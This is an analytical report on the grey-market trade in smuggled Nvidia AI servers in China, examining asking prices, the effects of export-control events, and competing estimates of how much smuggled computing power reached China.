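A Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Johor can turn to dealers in Shenzhen for Nvidia hardware. These dealers talk fairly freely to reporters about prices, because selling the chips is legal in China once the taxes are paid. Price is therefore the part of the smuggling business that outsiders can follow most easily.

### Asking prices since mid-2025

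Nearly all the published figures come from the Financial Times, Reuters, the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, and other outlets have repeated them. Morales relayed the Financial Times' prices of July 2025. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried the Reuters report of April 2026. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, summarised the Financial Times' findings in June, and Downing gave its figure for October. Washington Post reporters visited Shenzhen's electronics market in November. Three resellers gave the South China Morning Post the latest quotes, which appear in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). All the prices are for an eight-chip server.

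| Date | Server | Price in China | Price in the US | Gap | Original report and where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3–3.5 million yuan ($0.42–0.49 million) | about $0.3 million | about $0.15 million | Financial Times, in Morales |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan ($0.56 million) | $0.50 million | $0.06 million | Reuters, in The Standard |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million yuan ($1.0 million) | $0.55 million | $0.45 million | Reuters, in The Standard |
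| June 2026 | B300 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $0.40 million | $0.7 million | Financial Times, in Thubron |
| October 2026 | B300 | $2.8 million | $0.60 million | $2.2 million | Financial Times, in Downing |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | $3.0–3.4 million | $0.50–0.60 million | $2.4–2.9 million | Washington Post, in Ferreira |
| Start of December 2026 | B300 | 22 million yuan ($3.0 million) | $0.77–1.2 million | $1.8–2.2 million | South China Morning Post, in Freedom Bunker |

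The American price of the B200 follows from the reported premium of about 50 per cent.

On the published figures, a B300 server was quoted at four million yuan in China in late 2025, only about 12 per cent more than the American price. China charges 13 per cent value-added tax on most goods. If the quotes included that tax, smugglers paying the full American price would have made nothing. They were probably paying less than $500,000, since a front company that orders hundreds of servers can negotiate. In the formula from Becker and colleagues, a 12 per cent markup covers the loss of about one server in nine, but only if concealment is free and smugglers don't fear prison.

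A year later the price had risen five- or sixfold and the gap about fortyfold. When the two prices are close together, a small error in either one changes the gap by a large percentage. If the American price in late 2025 was $450,000, the gap was $110,000 rather than $60,000. A $50,000 error in November 2026 would change the gap by about 2 per cent. An elasticity is calculated from the percentage change in the gap, so an estimate that starts from late 2025 depends on a starting gap that is not known to within $50,000.

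### How far to trust the quotes

The table lists asking prices, and some of the dealers may have nothing to sell. Washington Post reporters saw gaming and workstation cards in Shenzhen but could not verify that any of the B300 servers existed, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*, a Bulgarian account of their visit. People familiar with the trade warned the New York Post that many sellers could be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. Several middlemen may be offering the same server, so five matching quotes could amount to one piece of evidence. Two of the resellers who spoke to the South China Morning Post said delivery took several weeks or longer, so at least some of these quotes are for servers that may still be outside China.

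The American price is also uncertain, ranging in the table from $400,000 to $1.2 million for what sounds like the same product. Server makers fit different amounts of memory, storage and networking around the eight chips, and some include years of support. A list price also differs from what a large customer pays. With a Chinese price of $3 million, the gap could be between $1.8 million and $2.6 million. This is why Freedom Bunker puts the Chinese price at 2.5 to 4 times the American one and Ferreira puts it at five to six times.

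A bank loan gives some independent support for the high prices. The Shanghai borrower that pledged a rack of 72 GB300 chips received 96 million yuan, or about $194,000 per chip. A B300 costs roughly $75,000 in the United States, based on an eighth of the price of a $600,000 server. If the rack was the only security, the bank must have thought it could sell the chips for well over the American price. The loan was about half the asking price per chip in Shenzhen, an ordinary ratio for a cautious lender. But the bank may also have relied on the borrower's other income, and the rack contains equipment that an eight-chip server doesn't.

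Some of the increase is unrelated to smuggling. The Standard reported an American price of about $550,000 for a B300 server in April 2026, up from around $500,000 in late 2025. Memory was getting more expensive worldwide, and each B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of it. Subtracting the American price from the grey-market price removes such increases, provided both prices are for similar servers.

### Older chips and rents inside China

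Prices for less advanced chips help to distinguish a shortage of smuggled servers from a general rise in demand. In 2023 a Shanghai seller asked 125,000 yuan for a banned A100 and 108,000 yuan for an A800, according to The Straits Times' *Thriving underground market for high-end chips in China after US export ban*. The A800 was still legal and differed mainly in having slower links between chips, and the seller asked only 16 per cent more for the banned version. These are one seller's prices, but they fit the theory that a legal substitute limits what smugglers can charge.

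The price of a server with A100s tripled in about half a year, from 200,000 yuan to 600,000 yuan by June 2026, while the price of B300 servers only doubled, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese companies had bought A100s in large numbers before the 2022 controls, and catching a front company in Thailand does not remove those chips from China. So the A100's price must have risen mainly because demand grew. Some buyers presumably needed more computing power of any kind. Others may have turned to old chips because they couldn't get or afford a B300, in which case the crackdown on smugglers raised the A100's price indirectly.

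Workstation cards show a similar pattern. Thubron reports that the RTX 6000 Pro, which the United States also bars from China, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000 by June. The price of the 6000D, a lawful card for the Chinese market, reportedly doubled, according to Downing. Enforcement against smugglers can't have made a lawful card scarce, but Nvidia had discontinued it, so even this increase wasn't due to demand alone.

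Rents in China were very low at first. In 2024 a server with eight A100s cost $6 an hour there and about $10 in the United States, according to Financial Times figures cited by GZERO Media. By April 2026 the rent for a B300 server had reached 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, or about $4.65 per chip per hour, which was close to the American rate of late 2025. In June the Financial Times found that Chinese rents often matched or exceeded American ones, according to Dagens PS's *Förbjudna Nvidia-chip säljs dyrt på svarta marknaden*.

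Rents can also be used to check the sale prices. At the April rent, an owner who had paid 7 million yuan for a server and leased it out would recover the money in 37 months. To recover 22 million yuan in the same time, the owner would have to charge almost 600,000 yuan a month. One reseller said B300 rents had risen nearly 10 per cent since mid-November but gave no figure in yuan. If the actual rent were 250,000 yuan a month, few owners could be paying 22 million yuan for servers to lease out, and at most a handful of desperate buyers would be paying the quoted price.

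### What individual brokers made

Purchase and resale values are both known for only two brokers in Epoch AI's list. Leslie Zhou made about $26,000 a chip before expenses, and Mike made about $10,000. A third broker, who calls himself William, arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation. William's purchase cost is unknown, but the resale price was $50,000 a chip. Zhou's works out at $51,500 and Mike's at about $48,000.

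These prices are close enough to suggest a fairly well-established market price for an H100-class chip. The margins differ because the chips' value at the manufacturer's price was $25,000 each for Zhou and $37,500 each for Mike. According to the indictment of Greg Lui, an H100 costs about $35,000, including its share of the server. At that cost, a resale price of $50,000 leaves a margin of $15,000 a chip, or $120,000 on an eight-chip server.

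Dealers in B200s were making similar sums in mid-2025, when Morales put the margin at more than $100,000 a server. One dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth, or between 800 and 950 servers at the prices of the time. If the gap was $150,000 a server, the chain from the front company to the final seller would have shared about $130 million, but Gate of the Era's share is unknown.

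No one has published both purchase and resale prices for the same servers since prices rose sharply in 2026. An anonymous trader told the New York Post that people in the business had earned around $15 million a month from B300s and other chips. That is the price of five servers if it means revenue, or the markup on about six if it means profit, so a trader earning that much would be selling only one or two servers a week.

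### The H20 stop of April to July 2025

A natural experiment is an event that changes one cause and leaves the others alone. The ideal one for estimating the circumvention elasticity would make Chinese buyers want more smuggled chips without making smuggling harder. Comparing the rises in the price gap and in the number of smuggled chips would then show how strongly smugglers respond to profit. The stop on H20 sales comes closest. It removed the best chip that Chinese companies could buy legally, and the H20 licence requirement itself did not affect smuggling routes.

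Smugglers moved at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips into China in the three months after the stop, according to a Financial Times investigation reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Epoch AI estimates that this sum bought about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, assuming 55 per cent of them were B200s. The H100e total doesn't depend much on that share. If all the money had gone on B200 servers, at about $455,000 each, it would have bought about 2,200 servers, or 40,000 H100e.

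China had lawfully bought about 1.5 million H20s, equal to 223,658 H100e, by the time of the stop, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a supply-side count by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Nvidia sold them over about five quarters, an average of about 45,000 H100e a quarter. Smugglers then brought in 44,000 H100e during the stop, which lasted about one quarter. That is 98 per cent of the average quarterly sales, but it does not necessarily mean that smuggling replaced 98 per cent of the supply lost to the stop.

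Smuggling was already a large business before April 2025, so that conclusion would be wrong. The offset rate counts only the additional smuggling that a control causes, so chips that would have been smuggled anyway must be subtracted from the total. Epoch AI compares two estimates for 2024, which work out at about 26,000 H100e a quarter from the Center for a New American Security and about 40,000 from Epoch itself. The table tries each as the amount smugglers would have brought in without the stop. The last row also assumes that the Financial Times found only two-thirds of the trade.

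| Smuggling without the stop (H100e) | Smuggling during the stop (H100e) | Increase (H100e) | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44,000 | 44,000 | 98% |
| 26,000 | 44,000 | 18,000 | 40% |
| 40,000 | 44,000 | 4,000 | 9% |
| 40,000 | 66,000 | 26,000 | 58% |

The last row is the fairest comparison of the four, because the 2024 estimates are meant to include undetected smuggling, while the billion dollars covers only what reporters could document. But two-thirds is a guess, and the evidence doesn't rule out one-half either, which would make the offset rate 107 per cent.

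The 45,000 figure is uncertain. H20s were already scarce in March 2025, and one distributor learned that chips promised to him had gone to others at higher prices, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*. Without the stop, Chinese companies might well have bought more than the earlier average. They had also known since January that Washington was considering restrictions, so some must have stocked up, and a company with a large stock of H20s would not need smuggled chips for a few months. The stop also covered AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308X, which sold in much smaller numbers.

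Counting in H100e also ignores memory, which is why many buyers wanted the H20. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. Nvidia had been selling about 300,000 H20s a quarter, with 96 gigabytes each. Even if all 24,000 smuggled chips had been B200s, which have at most 192 gigabytes, they would have replaced only 16 per cent of the lost memory. The halt in H20 sales might have done little harm to a company that trains models, but it would have hurt one that had planned to serve millions of chatbot users on H20s.

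Other things changed that spring besides the stop. Nvidia's partners were starting to ship B200s in quantity. Each B200 counts as more than two H100s, so smuggling measured in H100e would have grown even if the number of chips hadn't. The AI Diffusion Rule's May deadline also gave smugglers in Southeast Asia a reason to hurry. Some of the billion dollars may come from the same servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, which Epoch AI could not rule out.

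Even if the quantities were known exactly, calculating the elasticity would require the price gap before and after April, and there are no published B200 prices from before the stop. Suppose for illustration that the gap rose from $100,000 to $150,000 a server. If smuggling grew from 30,000 to 44,000 H100e, the elasticity would be about 0.9. If it grew from 15,000 to the same level, the elasticity would be about 2.7. Both values are compatible with what is known, but they have very different consequences for policy.

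The lull in the grey market after Washington eased its policy on H20 sales in July is weak evidence that buyers had turned to smugglers because they could not get H20s legally. No H20s had yet arrived under the new policy, so the buyers who held off may only have been waiting for them. Morales reports that other buyers still preferred the faster B200.

### The prosecutions of March 2026

Prices for B300 servers nearly doubled between late 2025 and April 2026. Industry sources told Reuters that the sharpest part of the rise was connected to the charges against Super Micro's co-founder. This makes sense, because when a big case becomes public, other distributors recheck their customers, and intermediaries who had thought prison unlikely charge more or quit.

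The date of the indictment is a poor guide to when supply fell, however. According to Epoch AI, BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before prosecutors made the charges public. If Company-1 was as important a supplier as prosecutors believe, the shortage would have begun with the hold, which may explain why prices had been climbing since early in the year. The publicity in March could have added fear to an existing shortage.

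Demand was also growing fast. Morgan Stanley reported that Chinese models' share of the world's token usage rose from 5 per cent to 32 per cent in the year to March 2026. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write.) The Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that usage in February and March was up to six or seven times the December level. Those companies needed more chips in the same weeks that prosecutors were finishing their case. They had hoped to get H200s, which both governments had approved, but none had arrived by April.

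The prosecutions may also have affected the buyers. The Standard reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid having Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear American sanctions. Such a company is likely to become more careful after a large criminal case, and may rent from a local data centre instead. It would then buy fewer smuggled servers itself, but the data centre would have a reason to buy more.

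If the prosecutions had only made smuggling harder, with none of these complications, the price rise would show how buyers respond to a shortage, which would help predict whether tougher enforcement raises or lowers smugglers' profits. The price rise still wouldn't show how smugglers respond to higher profits, because the profits and the difficulty of earning them would have changed together.

The largest increase came later, when the price of a B300 server rose from about 8 million yuan in June to the equivalent of roughly 19 million in October. Taiwan and Malaysia had stepped up their investigations, and Nvidia had introduced a list of approved buyers that cut the number of authorised customers in Asia by more than half, as Downing reports. No single event explains the increase. Downing also puts the year's supply of AI chips to China at no more than 3.5 million, against demand well above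 5 million.

Freedom Bunker argues that every crackdown cuts supply, raises prices and so increases the reward for the next smuggler. But the model from Becker and colleagues implies that part of that reward only makes up for a greater risk of arrest.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The price of smuggled servers hardly moved after BIS announced its rule on 16 November. It should have risen, because the rule, like the H20 stop, took away a lawful substitute. The Financial Times found servers selling for $2.8 million in October. In late November dealers asked 20 to 22 million yuan, at most 15 per cent more, and quotes from two dealers on the same day could easily differ by that much. Resellers told the South China Morning Post that the price had been steady for several weeks.

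Freedom Bunker reports that prices rose by almost 50 per cent in China and fell by 7 to 40 per cent elsewhere, and it attributes both changes to the rule. But the rise in China started from 15 million yuan "a few months ago", and more than half of it had already happened by October.

Rents responded more clearly, rising nearly 10 per cent in China after mid-November, while the Liquid Compute index for B300s fell about 7 per cent between late October and late November. Chinese rents thus rose some 18 per cent relative to rents elsewhere. This comparison is better than the Chinese figure alone because a worldwide influence, such as the cost of memory, would affect rents in both places. The 18 per cent figure is rough because the periods don't match and the Chinese number comes from one reseller.

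Reports of much bigger falls abroad call for some caution. Goldman Sachs passed on to clients a report that multi-year rents for some advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, mostly in Southeast Asia. None of the published rental indices showed a fall that large. A specialist JPMorgan consulted also saw no sign that new chips were lowering the price of older ones.

The sale price might have stayed flat for two reasons. Existing Chinese tenants can keep their chips until at least 17 February 2027, so most didn't need a replacement yet. Dealers may also have expected the rule, or something like it, after Nvidia told data centres in early November to limit their Chinese business. A server lasts for years, so a dealer who expects a shortage in the spring will ask for more today. One trader told the New York Post that the supply already in the market would run out within two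 or three months and that getting more into China would then be very hard. If other traders agree, the November price already included part of the rule's effect.

Smuggling may also have increased, with the extra supply holding the price down. The rule left thousands of B300s in Southeast Asia without the customers who were meant to rent them, and some may have been smuggled into China. About ten days later, Nvidia told its partners to stop server shipments to four countries in the region, which would have pushed the price up. Nvidia had also stopped shipping H200s to China, and it was without Jensen Huang as chief executive for eleven days that month. Shenzhen traders also blamed the uncertainty over his absence for high prices, according to Dir.bg. Because these events happened so close together, the rule's effect on prices cannot be isolated.

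### Why a price rise cannot reveal the elasticity

All three cases have what economists call an identification problem. The price of smuggled servers rises when demand grows and also when enforcement restricts supply. The number of servers smuggled rises in the first situation and falls in the second, but the price alone doesn't show which has happened.

The earlier illustration makes this exact. Smugglers supply A × g^η servers, where g is the price gap, η the circumvention elasticity and A the ease of circumvention. Let buyers want D × g^(−ε) servers, where D is the strength of demand and ε is the demand response from the earlier table. The market settles where the two are equal:

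g = (D / A)^(1 / (η + ε))

The formula depends only on the ratio of D to A, so doubling demand has the same effect on the gap as halving the ease of circumvention.

Between April and late November 2026, the gap on a B300 server rose from about $0.45 million to $2.4 million, a factor of 5.3. With η = 1 and ε = 0.5, smugglers were delivering 5.3 times as many servers in November as in April if stronger demand caused the whole increase, and 43 per cent as many if tougher enforcement caused it. A mixture of the two could produce any number in between, including no change.

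If η were 4 and enforcement had not changed, a price gap 5.3 times as wide would have increased smuggling about 800-fold, far more than the supply of B300s could support. So either smugglers respond much less strongly than that, at least within a few months, or smuggling became considerably harder during 2026, or both. This calculation assumes the asking prices are roughly right.

Better data on quantities would help less than one might expect. Suppose there were an accurate count of smuggled servers for every month of 2026, and enforcement had caused most of the price rise. The count would fall as the price gap widened, and a simple comparison of the two series would give an elasticity of about −0.5. This would measure how buyers responded to higher prices, but it could be misread as evidence that smugglers do less business when it becomes more profitable.

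Estimating η requires an event that changes demand without affecting the cost of smuggling. US policy changes rarely qualify, because Washington tends to tighten rules and step up enforcement at the same time. The Chinese government's decision to hold up approved H200s is a better candidate, because Beijing had its own reasons for removing this lawful substitute. But customs officers who were stopping lawful Nvidia chips may also have inspected more smuggled ones, which could have raised the cost of smuggling.

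## Estimates of how many chips reach China

Measuring how smugglers respond to profit requires quantities as well as prices. Nobody counts smuggled chips at the border, so researchers infer the number from criminal cases, dealers' accounts to reporters, and customs statistics. The most detailed study, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, estimates that 660,000 H100e of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

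Epoch estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways, once from known diversions and once from the size of the Chinese resale market, and combines the results. Both methods estimate the same total because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain abroad and then reach a user in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Working up from the known cases

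Epoch listed twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, which together involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. The smallest case involves a college student with six A100s. Epoch left out attempts known to have failed, so it counts only the 1,776 Hao Global chips believed to have reached China. Hsu's plea covers $160 million in exports and attempted exports, enough to buy more than twice as many chips.

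Two of the twelve cases make up almost 90 per cent of the total, and both figures are uncertain. Epoch attributes 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, to Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case. That implies a price of about $250,000 for an eight-chip server, which is rather low. At the $281,000 that Greg Lui allegedly paid for an H100 server and the roughly $300,000 that a B200 server cost, Company-1's $2.5 billion would have bought about 69,000 chips. The entry for Megaspeed, 111,000 H100e, counts all of its roughly 50,000 missing chips.

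Epoch allows for these doubts. It assumes that somewhere between half and all of Company-1's servers went to China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then takes a further discount for inaccurate reports, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent. Using the middle of each range, the cases shrink to:

(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has become public. Epoch's median estimate is about 25 per cent.

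| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 50% | 306,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch ran the full calculation as a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number and works out the total, producing a range of totals. The median was about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The 10 and 80 per cent rows of the table come close to the ends of that interval, so the detection rate alone could account for nearly all of the uncertainty.

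There is little evidence for any particular detection rate. Epoch used estimates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent) as guides. It argues that smuggling on this scale resembles financial fraud more than drug running, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. The comparison is sensible for companies that leave years of invoices, but it isn't direct evidence of the detection rate. Epoch gives the range for this rate as 10 to 80 per cent in its main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

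Dividing by a detection rate also assumes that undetected smuggling resembles detected smuggling, but large operations are probably easier to find. If Company-1 and Megaspeed were the only two operations of their size and all undetected ones were small, only the detected small cases should be multiplied by four. The total would then be about 225,000 H100e, which is below Epoch's blended range.

Later allegations make that unlikely. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which alleged that a network of companies in China and Singapore had helped move around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this. The investigation linked Megaspeed to the network, but the chips it described were H100s, H200s and some A100s, whereas Epoch took Megaspeed's missing chips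 to be mostly Blackwells, so the two sets of chips may overlap little. If the allegation is true and most of the chips moved before 2026, the cases Epoch knew about in April covered at most about half of the trade, and the detection rate could not have been 80 per cent. The Lui indictment, also published after Epoch's study, would add some 8,600 H100s.

### Working down from the dealers

The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch took the method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

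The number of dealers comes from two newspaper investigations in the summer of 2024. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising online and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch, like CNAS, estimated that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024.

Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate. Many of the distributors had only dozens of chips, while one vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The estimate uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The natural midpoint for such a wide range is the geometric mean, which is as many times larger than the low end as it is smaller than the high end. With about 75 dealers selling about 1,565 chips each, the estimated total is about 118,000 chips in 2024.

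Some buyers arrange their own imports without a reseller. To account for them, Epoch assumes that 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through the market reporters can see, with a range of 57 to 96 per cent, which raises its simple estimate from 118,000 chips to 144,000. Epoch chose such a high share because all the known diversions involved middlemen. But a large technology company that quietly set up its own shell company would be the hardest kind of smuggler to discover, so the absence of such companies from the known cases is only weak evidence that they are rare.

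Multiplying the number of dealers by the chips each sold gives a 2024 total of fewer than 8,000 chips using the lowest figures and 1.8 million using the highest. How likely these extremes are depends on how closely dealers' sales rise and fall together. If sales are assumed to vary independently, large and small ones cancel out and the total looks more precise than it is. If every dealer is assumed to sell the same unknown average, the total has a very wide range. Epoch chose an assumption between these two, combining a shock shared by the whole market with variation among individual dealers. This is reasonable, but it affects the width of the final interval, and no sales data exist to check it against.

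The evidence for 2025 is thinner because fewer reporters counted dealers, so Epoch widened its range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200. It also raised the upper limit on sales per dealer for the months when H20 sales were stopped, to allow for sellers as large as Gate of the Era. The resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

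### What happens when the two are blended

Epoch combines a diversion estimate, which has a median of 530,000, with a resale estimate of 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, above the midpoint of 615,000 even though Epoch gives more weight to the diversion estimate. It is this high because Epoch averaged the random draws from the two simulations, and both have a long tail of very high values.

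Suppose, for example, that each method is equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.4 million, so each has a median of 500,000. Averaging every possible pair of results, one from each method, gives nine equally likely values with a median of 800,000. The chance of the lowest value, 200,000, falls from one in three to one in nine.

Averaging the two methods therefore raises the median and narrows the interval. The narrowing is justified if the methods' errors are unrelated. This is partly true, since a wrong guess about detection does not affect the count of shops in Shenzhen. But both methods draw on the same small body of journalism, and three of the brokers appear in both. A more cautious approach would pick one method at random for each draw instead of averaging them. The median would then be between 530,000 and 700,000, with the bottom of the interval around 200,000 and the top between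 1.6 and 2.3 million.

The closeness of the two medians also means less than it seems to, because it depends on the assumed detection rate. At a rate of 50 per cent, which is well within Epoch's range, the diversion method would have given about 300,000, and the two estimates would have differed by more than a factor of two.

### CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two other public estimates are available. CNAS covered 2024 only, and ChinaTalk added a figure for 2025. The brackets hold 90 per cent intervals.

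| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | about 140,000 (17,000–772,000) | uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total, H100e | – | 452,000 (194,000–1,345,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. About a third of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate were A100s, each worth roughly a third of an H100, so Epoch converts the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100e. ChinaTalk reasoned that smugglers would bother only with the best chips and counted all 140,000 as one H100e each. With the CNAS mix, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000 H100e. For 2025, Epoch assumes a larger share of B200s and B300s than ChinaTalk does, about half the smuggled chips,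 and each of these counts as more than two H100e.

The three estimates share sources, so they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS. Epoch took its range for the number of dealers and its sales per dealer from CNAS too, and both 2025 estimates rely on the Financial Times report about $1 billion of chips and on the Super Micro indictment. Epoch also thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, for their comments. Seeking such comments is good practice, but it tends to make estimates more alike. An error in the 2024 newspaper counts would affect all three estimates.

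ChinaTalk acknowledges how much a single news story can change its estimate. Its median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants. Zakaria then raised the lower limit on smuggling in the simulation, and the median rose by 30 per cent to 312,000, although the charges did not change how many chips had reached China.

### The gap in the Malaysian customs records

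Customs statistics offer evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on indictments or on dealers willing to talk. The exporting and importing countries both record the goods traded between them, so their totals should roughly agree. The difference is called a mirror gap. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the figures for servers in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

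Smuggling could produce a gap in this direction because smugglers have more reason to deceive customs in Malaysia than in China. Malaysian trade records can reach American investigators, and since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for American AI chips leaving the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Selling the chips is legal in China, so a server can enter under its real description.

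Malaysian officers found a shipment of this kind in October 2026. The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that 30 AI servers in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport had papers describing them as electronic components. If they had gone on to China and been declared there as servers, China's recorded imports would have risen by about $12 million, with no matching entry in Malaysia's server exports.

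Mirror gaps also have innocent causes, but some are too small to matter here. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out. Even if these added 10 per cent to the $0.6 billion of recorded exports, they would explain only $60 million of the gap. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are counted in different years, but over a two-year period that affects only a few weeks of trade.

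Routing is a more serious possibility. Statisticians generally record imports by the country where the goods were made, and exports by the destination the exporter declares. If a factory in Johor sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, who resells it to a buyer in Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia makes many servers. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023 and that Super Micro's new capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Even at $100,000 a rack, Super Micro alone could ship $6 billion worth a year, so indirect sales could in principle account for the whole gap.

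If indirect routing explains the missing $3.2 billion, that amount should appear in Malaysia's recorded exports to places such as Singapore and Hong Kong. A server with restricted chips is contraband whether it travels directly or indirectly, but an ordinary office server is not. The average value per machine can help distinguish the two, because a server with eight B200s costs many times as much as an ordinary one.

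A gap can also arise if the two customs services file the same machine under different codes. The broad heading for computers covers both laptops and AI servers, so it is a poor guide to AI chips by itself. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. Those figures don't show how many of the machines stayed in Malaysia, but the country was receiving enough equipment to account for the gap, since two months of imports at the March rate would exceed it.

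Juniewicz describes the pattern as consistent with smuggling, and trade totals alone can't establish much more. If all $3.2 billion was smuggled servers, the number of chips depends on the model and on whether importers declared the factory price or the Chinese resale price. H100 servers at a resale price of $400,000 would come to 64,000 H100e, and B200 servers at $300,000 would come to about 196,000. The gap would then account for between a tenth and three-tenths of Epoch's median for all routes.

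That is useful support for the view that smuggling is a large business, because it comes from different evidence. It doesn't help much in choosing between 290,000 and 1.6 million, since servers also travel through other countries. Company-1's servers reportedly went through Thailand. The number of chips would also look too low if importers understated the value of servers to save on Chinese taxes.

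More detailed records account for only a small part of the Malaysian gap. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced were worth less than half a per cent of it. Malaysian customs has linked seizures worth a little over 100 million ringgit, or about $24 million, to the syndicate behind the airport shipment.

### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

Epoch's median estimate implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power physically in China at the end of 2025. Its interval implies a share between a little under a fifth and more than half. ChinaTalk's count has the advantage of including rented chips.

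| Source of China's computing power | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, smuggled chips make up a quarter of the stock inside China, but only 16 per cent of the total once overseas rentals are included. The rental figure is the least reliable in the table. ChinaTalk built it from known overseas projects, ranges for other data centres and a multiplier for undiscovered ones. If it's roughly right, renting gave Chinese companies about twice as much computing power as smuggling did.

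A separate ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the computing power needed to train and run China's AI models and also got about 2.8 million H100e. This supports the total but not the smuggling figure within it, because doubling the number of smuggled chips would raise the total only to about 3.3 million, well inside the interval.

An official Chinese figure doesn't settle the question either. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). An H100 does about one petaflop on 16-bit numbers, so if officials used that measure, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk estimates 1.36 million H100e from lawful and Chinese-made chips, or 1.82 million with smuggled chips included. The official figure falls between these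 totals, so it doesn't show whether officials counted the smuggled chips or how many there were.

Customs data give a similar overall picture. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate from October 2026 that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, counting the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's estimate of the stock inside China is 9 per cent of a world total of 20 million H100e. The two figures cover different periods, so the match is only approximate.

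Counting smuggled chips also changes which company appears to be China's main supplier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of computing power there, at least by the chips' rated speeds. ChinaTalk's figures for lawful sales also put Huawei ahead, with about 700,000 H100e to Nvidia's 440,000. Including smuggled chips, nearly all of which are Nvidia's, raises Nvidia's total to about 890,000 and puts it ahead of Huawei. Some of that capacity may be less useful than the total suggests, because Nvidia doesn't service smuggled machines and large clusters break down often.

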